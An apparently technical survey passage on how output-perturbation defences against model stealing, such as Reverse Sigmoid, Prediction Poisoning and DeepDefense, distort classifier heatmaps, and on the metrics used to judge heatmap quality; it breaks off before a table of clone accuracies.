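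Reverse Sigmoid, which bends each probability towards the middle of the scale, has a smooth curve and a more interesting gradient. With two classes, the rescaling factor α is 1, and the formula in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* has the slope

dỹ/dp = 1 − βγ · s(v)(1 − s(v)) / [p(1 − p)], with v = γ ln(p/(1 − p))

As p approaches 1, the denominator p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than the numerator, so the subtracted term grows without limit. For example, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2 are realistic settings, since Orekondy and colleagues varied β from 0 to 1 in their comparison and used a γ of 0.2 for four of their six datasets, including MNIST.

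| True probability | Returned, two classes | Slope, two classes | Returned, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.807 | 0.81 | 0.442 |
| 0.90 | 0.846 | 0.74 | 0.447 |
| 0.95 | 0.878 | 0.52 | 0.439 |
| 0.978 | 0.887 | about 0 | 0.419 |
| 0.99 | 0.883 | −1.06 | 0.397 |

With two classes, the gradients of the two probabilities are exact opposites, so the defended map is the clean map multiplied by the slope of the returned probability as a function of the original. At an original probability of 0.90 the multiplier is 0.74, and the heatmap is identical to the clean one after rescaling. Near 0.978 the multiplier reaches zero and the map vanishes. At 0.99 the multiplier is −1.06, so the heatmap highlights the evidence against the class and hides the evidence for it. The returned probability is still high, at 0.883, so the customer sees nothing unusual in it.

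The last column shows what happens with ten classes if the other nine always share the remaining probability equally. The returned value peaks at a true probability of about 0.90, so the reversal starts much earlier than with two classes. This happens because of α, which rescales the ten values to sum to 1. As the top class becomes more certain, the formula raises the nine small probabilities, and the rescaling lowers the top one. When the nine are unequal, as they nearly always are, their separate maps also enter the mixture. The calculation doesn't show how many images would be affected, since that depends on how confident the model is. But a well-trained classifier on an easy task often gives probabilities above 0.90, where Reverse Sigmoid would reverse the map.

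### Prediction Poisoning

For the cat photograph, Prediction Poisoning mixed the true probabilities with a distribution that gives fox a probability of 1, using weight α for the latter, and returned a cat score of (1 − α) p(cat). If α were constant, the cat map would only shrink by a fixed factor, and rescaling would restore it.

But α isn't fixed. Orekondy and colleagues set it by dividing the limit on the total change, ε, by the distance from the true probabilities to the corner. For the fox corner that distance is 2(1 − p(fox)), so the returned cat score depends on the fox probability as well:

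ỹ(cat) = p(cat) · [1 − ε / (2(1 − p(fox)))]

Differentiating this with ε = 0.5 gives a defended cat map of 0.73 M(cat) − 0.20 M(fox). The fox term has little effect in the worked example. The cat's body goes from slightly under a tenth as bright as the head to slightly over a tenth, and the plant stays negative. The effect would be larger if the second class had a strong map of its own, for instance because the photograph contained a fox.

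The heatmap for fox, the class whose score the defence inflates most, is unchanged. The returned score for fox simplifies to p(fox) + ε/2, and adding a constant to the true score does not change its gradient.

All of this assumes that the corner stays the same. The algorithm chooses the corner separately for each image, so a slight change to the image can switch it. If the corner switched from fox to dog, α would rise from 0.27 to 0.33 and the returned cat score would drop abruptly from 0.49 to 0.45. A gradient taken on either side of the switch misses this drop because it depends only on scores in the immediate neighbourhood. A customer who masks part of the image could cause the switch and see the drop. The drop of 0.04 is small compared with the head's true importance of 0.22, but larger in magnitude than the plant's −0.03.

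### Heatmaps built from queries

Masking involves no derivatives, but the error has a similar form. Occlusion, RISE and the plain least-squares form of LIME are all linear in the scores, and linearity is one of the four axioms that characterise the Shapley value. Cai and Wunder proved that their gradient-like method, GEEX, is linear too, given enough samples. For any linear method, with φ for the importance it assigns to a region and the same masks used throughout,

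φ(p + δ) = φ(p) + φ(δ)

The error in the heatmap is the heatmap of the perturbation. If the service added the same 0.1 to a class score for every masked version of an image, occlusion and the Shapley value would still give exactly the right heatmap. Errors appear when the perturbation varies from mask to mask.

Independent random noise is the easier kind to deal with. Suppose a customer sends N randomly masked images, half with the head visible and half with it hidden, and compares the two average scores. If each answer has independent, zero-mean noise with standard deviation σ, the error in the comparison has standard deviation 2σ/√N. For σ = 0.1 and 1,000 masks, that is about 0.006, small enough to detect the plant's effect of −0.03 as well as the head's. Plain occlusion compares only two noisy answers per region, so its error would be about 0.14, which could easily hide the plant's effect.

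With a deterministic perturbation, the customer gets the same answer each time they send the same image, so repeating a query doesn't help. Orekondy and colleagues likewise found that their defence held up against an attacker who queried each image several times, even with random cropping and flipping. Using more masks makes the estimate more precise, but it converges to φ(p) + φ(δ) rather than φ(p). The φ(δ) term vanishes only if the perturbation is unrelated, on average, to whether the region is visible.

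Under Reverse Sigmoid the two are closely related, because the perturbation depends on the true score. An example is the earlier two-class model, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, and an image with a true score of 0.995.

| | True score | Returned score | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.995 | 0.874 | −0.121 |
| Region hidden | 0.950 | 0.878 | −0.072 |
| Importance of the region | 0.045 | −0.004 | −0.049 |

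Hiding the region makes the model less certain, but the returned score rises. The perturbation adds −0.049 to the region's true importance of 0.045, so the region looks like evidence against the class it supports.

Regions with a large effect keep the correct sign. If hiding a region lowered the true score to 0.60, the returned score would fall to 0.59, and the region would get an importance of 0.28 instead of 0.395. The sign is wrong only when the true score falls but stays above about 0.94. This is still a serious restriction, because when the model is very sure about an image, hiding any one small patch may barely lower the score. A customer could get around this by using larger masks, but the map would be coarser.

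### Why a small change in the output can mean a large change in the map

It would be convenient if an owner could protect heatmaps simply by keeping the perturbation small. For occlusion this works, provided that the limit is well below the effect of the region in question. Gradients come with no such guarantee, and a ripple shows why. Let the service return

ỹ = p + 0.001 sin(10,000 p)

The returned score is always within 0.001 of the true score p, but its slope with respect to p is 1 + 10 cos(10,000 p), which ranges from −9 to 11. Two nearly identical photographs whose true scores differ by only 0.0003 could therefore get opposite heatmaps.

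Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, built a ripple like this into a real network, VGG-16. They added a channel containing a meaningless picture, which a small random network computed from the input. They then added a sawtooth function of that channel to every logit. The function climbs steeply and drops back to zero each time it reaches 0.01. The steep climb gave the channel a very large gradient, so Grad-CAM showed the meaningless picture. Accuracy on the ImageNet validation images stayed at 71.592%. Viering and colleagues suggest that a company might want to do this so it can distribute a useful model without revealing how it works.

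Their sawtooth adds the same amount to every logit, so it cancels in the softmax and would not affect a probability map. It could easily be adapted, though, by adding it to the cat logit alone, which would change the cat probability by at most 0.0025. But the sawtooth rises with a slope of 100 at their settings, so where the cat probability is 0.67, it would add a slope of about 22 to that probability.

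A heatmap can also change when the model stays fixed and the image changes imperceptibly. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues took pairs of ImageNet photographs and altered one of each pair until its heatmap matched the other's. In one example, a photograph of a dog got the heatmap of a cat. They did this for 100 randomly selected images with each of six explanation methods. Every classification stayed the same, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001.

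They also proved what would prevent it. Consider all the images for which the network gives the same output. They form a surface, and the gradient at each image points at a right angle to it. On a flat surface the gradient always points the same way, while on a sharply curved one it can swing round over a short distance. For networks with smooth activation functions, and under mild conditions,

‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(x, x₀)

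where h is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ is the largest curvature of the surface in the neighbourhood, and d is the length of the shortest path between the two images along the surface. A limit on the change in output appears nowhere in the bound. What helps is a limit on curvature, and Dombrowski and colleagues got one by replacing the network's sharp-cornered activation functions with rounded ones while computing the explanation. This recovered the original heatmaps. Averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, a method called SmoothGrad, had a similar effect.

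Tang and colleagues object that rounded activations aren't enough, because earlier researchers had manipulated heatmaps on networks that already used them. They retrained the network instead. Under the strongest untargeted manipulation they tried on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, the retrained network's ranking of pixels by importance had a correlation of 0.686 with the original ranking, compared with 0.536 for rounded activations alone.

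Smoothing would remove most of the error caused by the sine ripple, because the slope of the altered probability, averaged over a stretch of 0.1 in the true probability, is between 0.98 and 1.02. It would help much less with Reverse Sigmoid, where the slope of the altered probability is negative for true probabilities from 0.978 to 1, so nearby images mostly share the error. Between true probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99, Reverse Sigmoid's perturbation only doubles in size, from 0.054 to 0.107, but its slope grows almost eightfold, from −0.26 to −2.06. An owner who wanted to protect gradient heatmaps would have to limit the perturbation's slope as well as its size.

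Even if a defence left a model's outputs unchanged on every real photograph, that wouldn't guarantee unchanged heatmaps. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) make the common assumption that real data lie on a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible inputs, where most arrangements of pixels look like static. Two models can agree everywhere on that surface and still have different gradients in the directions that lead off it. The paper proves that for any classifier and any target map, there is another classifier with the same outputs on all the data and a gradient map close to the target. After a suitable rescaling, the mean squared difference between that gradient map and the target is at most d/D, where d is the dimension of the surface and D is the dimension of the input. This ratio is tiny for images if the assumption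 holds.

Their simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third input, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Since 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax. The gradient now makes gender seem almost irrelevant, although gender affects the decisions exactly as much as before.

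These results show that this much damage is possible, which rules out a guarantee based on accuracy or on the size of the change, but they don't show that ordinary defences cause it. Viering, Dombrowski, Anders and their colleagues all set out to produce misleading heatmaps, whereas a defence such as Prediction Poisoning is designed only to mislead a clone. Prediction Poisoning's formula also contains no fast ripple, though it does contain jumps. The results are most worrying for Nasty Teacher, which retrains the whole network and checks only its accuracy.

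Masking has the same problem. A photograph with a grey square over the cat's head isn't a natural photograph, so it lies off the surface that Anders and colleagues describe. Two models that agree on every ordinary picture can disagree about the masked one, and a customer who compares masked scores would then get a different heatmap from each model.

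## How heatmap quality is measured

According to the formulas, some defences would shrink, blank or reverse a heatmap, but how often this happens has to be measured. The many measures in use assess whether the defended heatmap is similar to the clean one, whether it is faithful (meaning that it reflects what the model used), or whether it helps a person do anything better.

A map can do well on one measure and badly on another. If the clean map was misleading, a defence that preserves it perfectly still gives the customer a misleading map. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a set of guidelines for language software, recommends keeping human judgement and user performance out of any test of faithfulness, on the grounds that people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

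### Similarity to the clean map

Similarity is the easiest of the three to measure, because the owner has both maps. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the pixels. Rank the n pixels of each map from brightest to darkest, and let d be the difference between a pixel's two ranks. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

The rank correlation is 1 when two maps rank their regions in the same order, −1 when the order is reversed and about 0 when the maps are unrelated. It ignores the sizes of the values, so it would not detect a defence that made every region almost equally bright without changing the order. It can also understate a reversal if Grad-CAM has set the negative values to zero. In the earlier cat example, the reversed map's correlation with the clean map is −1 before that step and −0.54 after it.

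Top-k overlap is the share of the k brightest pixels in the clean map that are also among the k brightest in the defended map. Changes confined to the dimmer pixels don't affect it. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two maps for average brightness, contrast and pattern, and identical maps score 1. Visible changes in shape lower the score, but averaging over windows can hide a small region that has changed completely.

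*Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM* (Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues, 2022) turns SSIM into a dissimilarity score, (1 − SSIM)/2, and uses it to compare Grad-CAM maps of faces before and after an attack that adds faint noise to the photograph. On the network ResNet50, accuracy rose from 90.5% to 91.9% under the weakest attack, yet the average dissimilarity was 0.13. The strongest attack raised the average dissimilarity to 0.29.

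Piland and colleagues compared heatmaps by scaling each to run from 0 to 1 and taking the mean squared error between them. On 5,000 ImageNet images, fine-tuning that pushed heatmaps to the edges of the picture changed ResNet-50's Grad-CAM maps by 0.232 and the mean version of DiffGradCAM by 0.057. The researchers rejected deletion and insertion tests, described below, because they measure how a score changes when pixels are missing rather than how far training can move a map. A deletion test might still detect a map that had been pushed to the edges, since removing the edges of a photograph seldom changes the prediction much, but it couldn't measure how far that map was from the clean one.

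All of these numbers need a baseline, because some heatmaps change even when the model doesn't. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) found in *SAM*, using 1,735 ImageNet images, that LIME often gives a different map when only the random seed changes. An owner who compares a defended LIME map with a clean one should therefore also compare two clean maps made with different seeds.

High similarity scores can also be misleading. Bansal and colleagues compared SmoothGrad maps from an ordinary ResNet with plain gradient maps from a network trained to resist small changes to the image. As SmoothGrad averaged over more noisy copies, the SSIM between the two sets of maps rose by up to 1.4 times, although the networks had not changed. Smoothing can repair some of the damage from a rippling perturbation, but part of any gain in similarity may come from the smoothing itself rather than from that repair.

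### Average Drop, deletion and insertion

Most tests of faithfulness hide part of the image and watch the score. Average Drop keeps what the heatmap highlights. In the form that Cai gives,

AD = (100/N) Σᵢ max(0, yᵢ − oᵢ) / yᵢ

where N is the number of images, yᵢ is the class probability for the whole image i, and oᵢ is the probability after multiplying the image, pixel by pixel, by its heatmap. If the cat probability falls from 0.67 to 0.60, the drop is 10%. Lower is better, because the highlighted part was then nearly enough for the prediction. Another version keeps a fixed share of the pixels, such as the brightest 15%, and blanks the rest.

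Cai ran the multiplying version on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. With ResNet-18, Grad-CAM had an Average Drop of 18.7%, while maps that combined the same channels using random weights scored 71.2%. A companion measure, Average Drop in Deletion, removes what the heatmap highlights, so higher is better. Grad-CAM scored 51.9% on it, and the random-weight maps scored 19.6%.

Deletion and insertion curves use the heatmap's ranking of all the pixels. Deletion removes pixels a few at a time, starting with those brightest in the heatmap, and records the class probability after each step. With a good map the probability falls quickly, so the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and puts the pixels back in the same order, so a large area is better. Both curves depend only on this order, so they don't change if the relative brightness of regions changes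 but the order stays the same.

Testing a heatmap by keeping only the region it highlights can give the opposite result from testing it by removing that region. Suppose the model can answer "cat" from the cat's head alone or from its body alone. A map that highlights only the head does perfectly when the test keeps the head. When the test removes the head, the score doesn't change, so the same map scores badly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) calls the keeping test sufficiency and the removal test comprehensiveness, and proves that the two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

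Perturbing the outputs can also distort the measurement, because Cai's formula uses the softmax probabilities that the defence alters. Suppose that keeping only the highlighted part lowers the true cat probability from 0.67 to 0.45, a drop of 33%. If Model-Guardian adds its constant of 0.5 to every class in both answers, the returned values are 0.47 and 0.38, and the drop is 19%. The heatmap seems to have improved, although it hasn't changed. Reverse Sigmoid can cause a larger error. In the earlier two-class example, it turns a fall from 0.995 to 0.950 into a rise from 0.874 to 0.878, which the formula counts as a drop of zero, a perfect result. An owner who alters only the outputs should compute these measures on the unaltered probabilities.

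### A damaged map of 20 pixels

DeepDefense, the defence by Lee and colleagues that adjusts the model for each query, was tested with Average Drop, so we need to know what damage this measure can miss. Suppose a heatmap of 20 pixels, with values from 20 down to 1, is exactly right. The class score is the sum of the visible pixels' values, which is 210 when all are visible. A defence leaves the three brightest pixels (15% of the map) unchanged and reverses the order of the other 17. The pixel worth 1 now has a heatmap value of 17, the pixel worth 2 has 16, and so on.

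The fixed-share version of Average Drop keeps the same three pixels under both maps. They are worth 57 of the 210 points, so the drop is 73% either way. For the rank correlation, the three brightest pixels have d = 0, and the others have differences of 16, 14, 12 and so on down to 0 and back up to 16. The squares add up to 1,632, and

ρ = 1 − (6 × 1,632) / (20 × 399) = −0.23

| Measure | Clean map | Damaged map |
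|---|---|---|
| Average Drop, brightest 15% kept | 73% | 73% |
| Average Drop, image multiplied by the heatmap | 33% | 54% |
| Overlap with the clean map, top 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Overlap with the clean map, top 10 | 100% | 30% |
| Rank correlation with the clean map | 1 | −0.23 |
| Mean squared error from the clean map | 0 | 0.23 |
| Area under the deletion curve, as a share of the full score | 0.34 | 0.54 |

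Deleting the pixels in random order would give an average area of 0.50, so the damaged map is worse than a random one on this measure. The fixed-share Average Drop, however, is the same for the damaged map as for a perfect one. The damage doesn't affect a reader who looks only at the three brightest pixels, but in the full map the least important pixel is almost as bright as the third most important.

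### Why masked images distort the scores

Masked photographs lie outside the training data, so training did little to determine how the network responds to them. When a black block covers a cat's head, the score may fall because the evidence is hidden or because the block's sharp edges activate the wrong filters, and the measure can't distinguish these causes. If almost any black block makes the score collapse, good and bad heatmaps get similar results.

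In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) saw this happen with a classifier of breast MRI scans. They ran deletion on 116 test scans and compared several ways of removing a patch. When they replaced patches with an extreme dark value, every class-specific method had an area between 0.346 and 0.358 and a random order had 0.355, so the test could barely distinguish a heatmap from noise. The classifier was a transformer, which combines patches through a computation called attention, so they could also leave a patch out of that computation without inventing any pixels. The random order then had an area of 0.512 and Grad-CAM had 0.336.

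The choice of replacement also changed which method ranked first, although the top two methods were within the margin of error. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking might not hold for a stronger one. The collapse under dark patches is harder to dismiss because it affected all the methods.

Gentler replacements for removed pixels help keep the test images closer to natural ones. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) swaps in a heavily blurred copy of the image, 1.8% of the pixels at a time. ROAD (Remove and Debias) fills in removed pixels from their neighbours and adds some noise. It then measures the difference between the score after removing the least important pixels and the score after removing the most important ones, and averages that difference over several amounts of removal.

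A retrained network such as Nasty Teacher may also respond to masked images differently from the original. If its deletion curve is worse, either the heatmap or the response to masking may have changed. Testing both networks' heatmaps on the original network, and then on the retrained one, would separate these causes.

### Worthless maps with good scores

Another way to test a measure is to give it a map that explains nothing. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) did this with Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except for a zero in the top left corner. Multiplying an image by this map changes almost nothing, so Average Drop is close to zero. The paper's remedy, ADCC, combines Average Drop with Complexity, which penalises maps that highlight too much, and Coherency, which checks that the map stays similar when the method runs again on the masked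 image.

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, showed that the remedy can be gamed too. Their HalfCAM is a heatmap set to 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Applying it only dims the picture, which the networks still recognise, and the heatmap counts as only half highlighted. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM's Average Drop and ADCC values were comparable with those of real methods. It scored low on ROAD and on ARCC, the researchers' own measure, which replaces Average Drop with ROAD.

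Domeniconi and colleagues then built a dataset for which the correct heatmap is known. They pasted six kinds of geometric shape onto crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes whose content has no relation to the class. Networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have used the shapes, and a correct heatmap should highlight only those. The researchers produced maps with ten heatmap methods. Of all the measures, Average Drop correlated most weakly with the maps' true quality. It also came last on FunnyBirds, a separate set of artificial birds with removable parts. ARCC did best on the shapes and about as well as ROAD on the birds. The researchers accept that the shapes dataset lacks the variety of natural scenes, but the result agrees with the one from the trick maps.

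ROAD also has a limitation, because it uses only the order of the pixels, not their values. When the researchers raised every value of one map to the power of 1/8, which makes most of the picture bright, its ROAD score stayed at 0.71 while its ARCC score fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

The fixed-share version of Average Drop resists Fake-CAM and HalfCAM because no map can keep more than 15% of the pixels. However, as in the 20-pixel example, the order of the pixels below the cutoff does not affect the score.

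### Other tests of faithfulness

Infidelity asks whether the heatmap predicts changes in the score. Let I be a random change subtracted from the image x, φ the heatmap and s the class score. Infidelity is the average of

(φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

and lower is better. If I hides one pixel at a time, the clean 20-pixel map has an infidelity of 0 and the damaged one 1,632/20, or about 82. This measure would catch most of the damage in the earlier sections, but it depends on the scale of the map. A defence that halved every value would raise infidelity, although rescaling makes the picture identical for the customer. It also depends on which changes the tester picks.

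Sensitivity is the largest change in the heatmap, ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖, over all changes δ to the image below some small size. It would expose a defence whose heatmaps differ sharply between nearly identical images. But rounding produces a blank heatmap, which would get a perfect score because it never changes. A heatmap that is wrong in the same way for every nearby image would also score well.

Localisation compares the map with an object that a person has marked. In the pointing game, the map's brightest point has to fall inside the marked area. The reversed cat map, which highlights only the houseplant, would fail this test. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that a network may use different features from those people use, so a match with human expectation doesn't prove that a map is faithful. If most cats in the training data sat beside houseplants, the model might rely on the plant. A defence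 that moved the bright spot from the plant to the cat would then make the map less faithful but improve its localisation score. The score is also unstable. When Bansal and colleagues changed the size of an occlusion patch by one pixel, the maps stayed almost identical, but the localisation error on ordinary networks varied by about 10% of its average.

Retraining addresses the problem that masked images look unlike the network's training data. The tester removes the highlighted pixels from the training images, trains a new network on what is left, and checks how much accuracy it loses. A large loss means that the pixels mattered. According to Poolpol and colleagues, several heatmap methods scored close to random on ROAR, the original benchmark of this kind. ROAR scores a method over a whole dataset, so a defence that ruined one in fifty customers' heatmaps would barely change the result.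 The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class, for example when it matches the outline of a cat.

Randomisation tests replace the network's trained weights with random ones and redraw the map. A map that hardly changes can't be explaining what the network learned. Bansal and colleagues note that some methods fail this test and behave like edge detectors. Their maps would get excellent similarity scores under almost any defence, because they never depended much on the model. Passing the test proves little, though, since a reversed map also changes when the weights do.

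Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) list four conditions for a trustworthy test in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. The test should leave the model unchanged, keep the images close to the training data, have a correct answer to check against, and be sensitive to changes in the heatmap. In their assessment, deletion and insertion use images too far from the training data, retraining changes the model, and none of these tests has a correct answer.

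Their own benchmark, BackX, uses a network trained to give a chosen label whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. The correct heatmap for that label should highlight the trigger. To test a heatmap, they replace the pixels it highlights most with those from the same photograph without the trigger, then check whether the network goes back to the original label. The resulting image is nearly a normal photograph, so the distortion from masking is small, though they concede it isn't zero. Nobody seems to have tried this on a defended heatmap. A model's owner could do so by planting a trigger in a test copy, switching on the defence and checking whether the heatmap still highlights the trigger.

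Shanklin and colleagues don't expect these disagreements to go away. They think "faithful" leaves several choices open, such as which changes to the image to consider and how to average over them, and that these choices must depend on what the explanation is for. Their case study is the notice that American lenders must send listing the principal reasons for refusing credit. For a short list like that, a defence that disturbed only the lower ranks would do little harm, and top-k overlap would be a sensible measure. A doctor looking for every suspicious area of a scan needs more of the heatmap to be right.

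### Whether people do better with high-scoring maps

Many user studies collect opinions. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students each viewed 60 pairs of images and heatmaps and rated how far they agreed that the map gave enough information and that they trusted the classification. Such ratings can show which maps people like, but they wouldn't reveal that a convincing defended map was wrong.

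*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) proposes a test of performance. People study examples of a model's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predict its output on new images. The usefulness of a heatmap method is

accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

so anything above 1 means that the heatmaps helped. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the results of a study that used a utility score of this kind. On ImageNet, no method beat the baseline. Faithfulness scores were poor predictors of usefulness, and on two other tasks, telling huskies from wolves and classifying leaves, the correlation was negative.

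Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, had people classify images with an AI system's help. Heatmaps were no more effective than similar pictures from the training set. On the harder task of naming dog breeds, human-AI teams using heatmaps did worse than the AI alone. Automatic scores again correlated poorly with how well the teams did.

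Given these findings, neither a small fall in a faithfulness score nor an unchanged score shows whether a defence leaves customers worse off. None of these studies gave people maps from a model with perturbed outputs, so it is unknown how much a damaged map harms the people who use it.

### A minimum set for a defended heatmap

No single measure covers all three questions, but a fairly short list detects the kinds of damage the formulas predict. The owner should draw the clean and defended maps with the same method, images and class. For a defence that edits only the outputs, the scores should come from the unaltered probabilities. For a retrained network, they should come from the network that made the customer's prediction, with the original network as a second check.

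| Question | Measurement | Reference points |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the clean map? | Rank correlation before the positive-part step; top-k overlap for several k; SSIM of the finished maps | Two clean maps with different random seeds; clean maps of unrelated images |
| Faithful to the model? | Deletion and insertion curves, with at least two ways of replacing pixels | The clean map; a random map |
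| Does the method depend on the model at all? | Similarity of the clean map before and after randomising the weights | The similarity between the clean and defended maps |
| Useful to a person? | Accuracy at predicting the model's label | The clean map; no map |

Average Drop can stay on the list for comparison with older work, as long as the owner says which version it is. Heatmaps built from queries need the same checks, with the returned scores used to draw the map and the true scores used to judge it.

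Averages aren't enough for any of these measures. If a defence leaves 90% of the maps untouched and exactly reverses the other 10%, the mean rank correlation is still 0.8. The owner should also report the share of images with a negative correlation, separately for predictions above and below a probability of about 0.90. With ten classes, the formula for Reverse Sigmoid predicts that reversals begin at about that probability.

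## DeepDefense, the experiment that measured heatmaps under a defence

Among defences that alter class probabilities, DeepDefense appears to be the only one whose designers scored the protected model's heatmaps both with and without the defence. Lee and colleagues presented it in 2022 at IJCAI, a large AI conference. In their experiments, the defence consistently made clones far less accurate, though they tested only one kind of attacker. The heatmaps' Average Drop barely changed on average, but this score could fail to reflect a good deal of damage to individual maps.

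### An attacker who trains on heatmaps

The attacker sends an image and receives class probabilities and a heatmap. The clone learns to match both by minimising

cross-entropy + λ Σ (H − H_A)²

Here H is the returned heatmap, H_A is the clone's heatmap for the same image, and the sum runs over every cell. The weight λ sets how much the heatmaps count. Milli and colleagues had used this loss in an earlier attack.

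The owner wants to make the clone less accurate while preserving the order of the k most probable classes and the order of the heatmap's values from brightest to dimmest. Lee and colleagues let the heatmap's values change but preserve their order, because they take the values to express relative importance.

They also wanted a defence that assumes nothing about the attacker. Two of the rival defences they tested, Adaptive Misinformation and Ensemble of Diverse Models (EDM), rely on attack queries looking different from the training data, so the owner needs some idea of what attackers will send. In a later talk on this work, *Securing AI Models* (Lee, 2024), the paper's corresponding author, Sangkyun Lee, said that EDM lost its protective effect without such knowledge. The DeepDefense paper also says that Prediction Poisoning requires the owner to know the attacker's model and loss. That overstates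 the problem, since Orekondy and colleagues got their best results from a stand-in network with random weights.

### A new model for every query

For every query from any user, the service copies the protected model, adjusts the copy's weights, and returns the copy's probabilities and heatmap. Nobody outside the company sees the protected model's own output.

The adjustment targets the weight gradient, which records how fast the score of the predicted class would change if each weight changed slightly. Networks learn by following gradients of this kind, so Lee and colleagues treat them as the critical information to hide. They try to turn the copy's weight gradient until it is at right angles to the original's, where the cosine of the angle is zero:

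L_orth = α |cos(bottom gradients)| + (1 − α) |cos(top gradients)|

For Grad-CAM, the bottom part of the network produces the activation maps, and the top part turns them into probabilities. Lee and colleagues handle the parts separately because, in their experience, a heatmap is more sensitive to changes in the activations than in the top part's gradients. The defence therefore has less room for misdirection in the bottom part, and the owner can set the balance with α. For Gradient ⊙ Input, the whole network counts as the top part.

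The case for DeepDefense is experimental, because the paper doesn't prove that a right angle between these gradients will mislead a clone. The attacker receives only the probabilities and the heatmap, not the weight gradients. Prediction Poisoning calculates how an answer would change a stand-in clone, whereas DeepDefense changes the copy of the protected model and relies on that copy's outputs to mislead the clone.

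Two penalties protect the orderings. Let s₁, s₂, … be the classes in the original model's order, and let p̃ be the copy's probabilities. The penalty for the classes is

L_pred = Σ max(0, p̃(sᵢ₊₁) − p̃(sᵢ)) + max(0, m − p̃(sₖ))

where the sum covers the top k classes and m is the highest probability outside them. The penalty is zero when the top k classes are in the right order and above all the others.

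For the heatmap, let a₁, a₂, … be the cells from brightest to dimmest in the clean map, and let H̃ be the copy's map:

L_heat = Σ h(dᵢ), where dᵢ = max(0, H̃(aᵢ₊₁) − H̃(aᵢ))

The function h is the Huber loss. It equals d²/2 for differences up to 0.3 and 0.3(d − 0.15) for larger ones, so a few very bright cells can't dominate the total. The full loss is

L = L_orth + λ₁ L_pred + λ₂ L_heat

Because adjusting every layer would be slow, Lee and colleagues measure each layer's sensitivity, which is the total size of its weight gradients averaged over a set of images. They select the most sensitive layers first, stopping when the selected layers account for at least 90% of the total sensitivity. For ResNet-18, this meant seven or eight layers.

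### One query, step by step

Suppose the query is the cat photograph, with true probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox. Lee's toy heatmap has four cells, with clean values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2.

The copy starts with the original weights, so its gradients match the original's. Both cosines and L_orth start at 1, and both penalties start at zero. Gradient descent then changes the weights to reduce L_orth, and the penalties increase the loss whenever an ordering breaks.

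Suppose the process returns probabilities of 0.50 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.30 for fox. With k = 1, the class penalty is zero because cat is still first. With k = 2, it would be 0.10 because fox has overtaken dog. In Lee's example, the heatmap values become 0.85, 0.73, 0.5 and 0.1. Their order is the same, so the heatmap penalty is zero, although two values have moved by 0.1.

The heatmap penalty would also be zero for values of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87. A map with those values ranks the cells correctly, but it would look uniformly bright to a customer.

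The penalty is also weak against many small inversions, because h squares small differences. Consider a Grad-CAM map of 14 by 14 cells, with values spaced evenly from 1 to 0. Reversing the whole map creates 195 inversions of about 0.005 each, with a combined penalty of only 0.0026. A single inversion of 0.2 has a penalty of 0.02, nearly eight times as much. The paper doesn't report the value of λ₂, so it is unclear how strongly the optimisation resisted gradual changes like this, and only experiments can show whether the maps survived.

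### How accurate the clones were

Lee and colleagues protected five image classifiers. The attacker had no images from the original training sets.

| Dataset | Protected network | Its accuracy | Attacker's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | LeNet | 99.49% | Fashion-MNIST |
| KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) | LeNet | 99.49% | MNIST |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | WRN16-4 | 95.21% | CIFAR-100 |
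| Flowers-17 (17 kinds of flower) | ResNet-18 | 95.96% | ImageNet |
| CUBS-200 (200 bird species) | ResNet-34 | 73.94% | ImageNet |

Lee and colleagues used three heatmap methods: Grad-CAM, Gradient ⊙ Input and Relevance-CAM. Relevance-CAM works like Grad-CAM but weights the activation maps by relevance scores, obtained by passing the class score backwards through the network. The attacker made 2,500, 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 queries. It knew the protected network's architecture and heatmap method, which makes the test harder for the defence. They set k to 1 and tuned the rival defences so that none lowered the protected model's accuracy.

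DeepDefense produced the least accurate clones on every dataset and with every heatmap method. Extra queries hardly helped the attacker against it, but clones trained on many queries under Adaptive Misinformation or EDM were nearly as accurate as they would have been without a defence.

The choice of k makes a large difference. This table gives the clone's accuracy when the service returned Grad-CAM maps.

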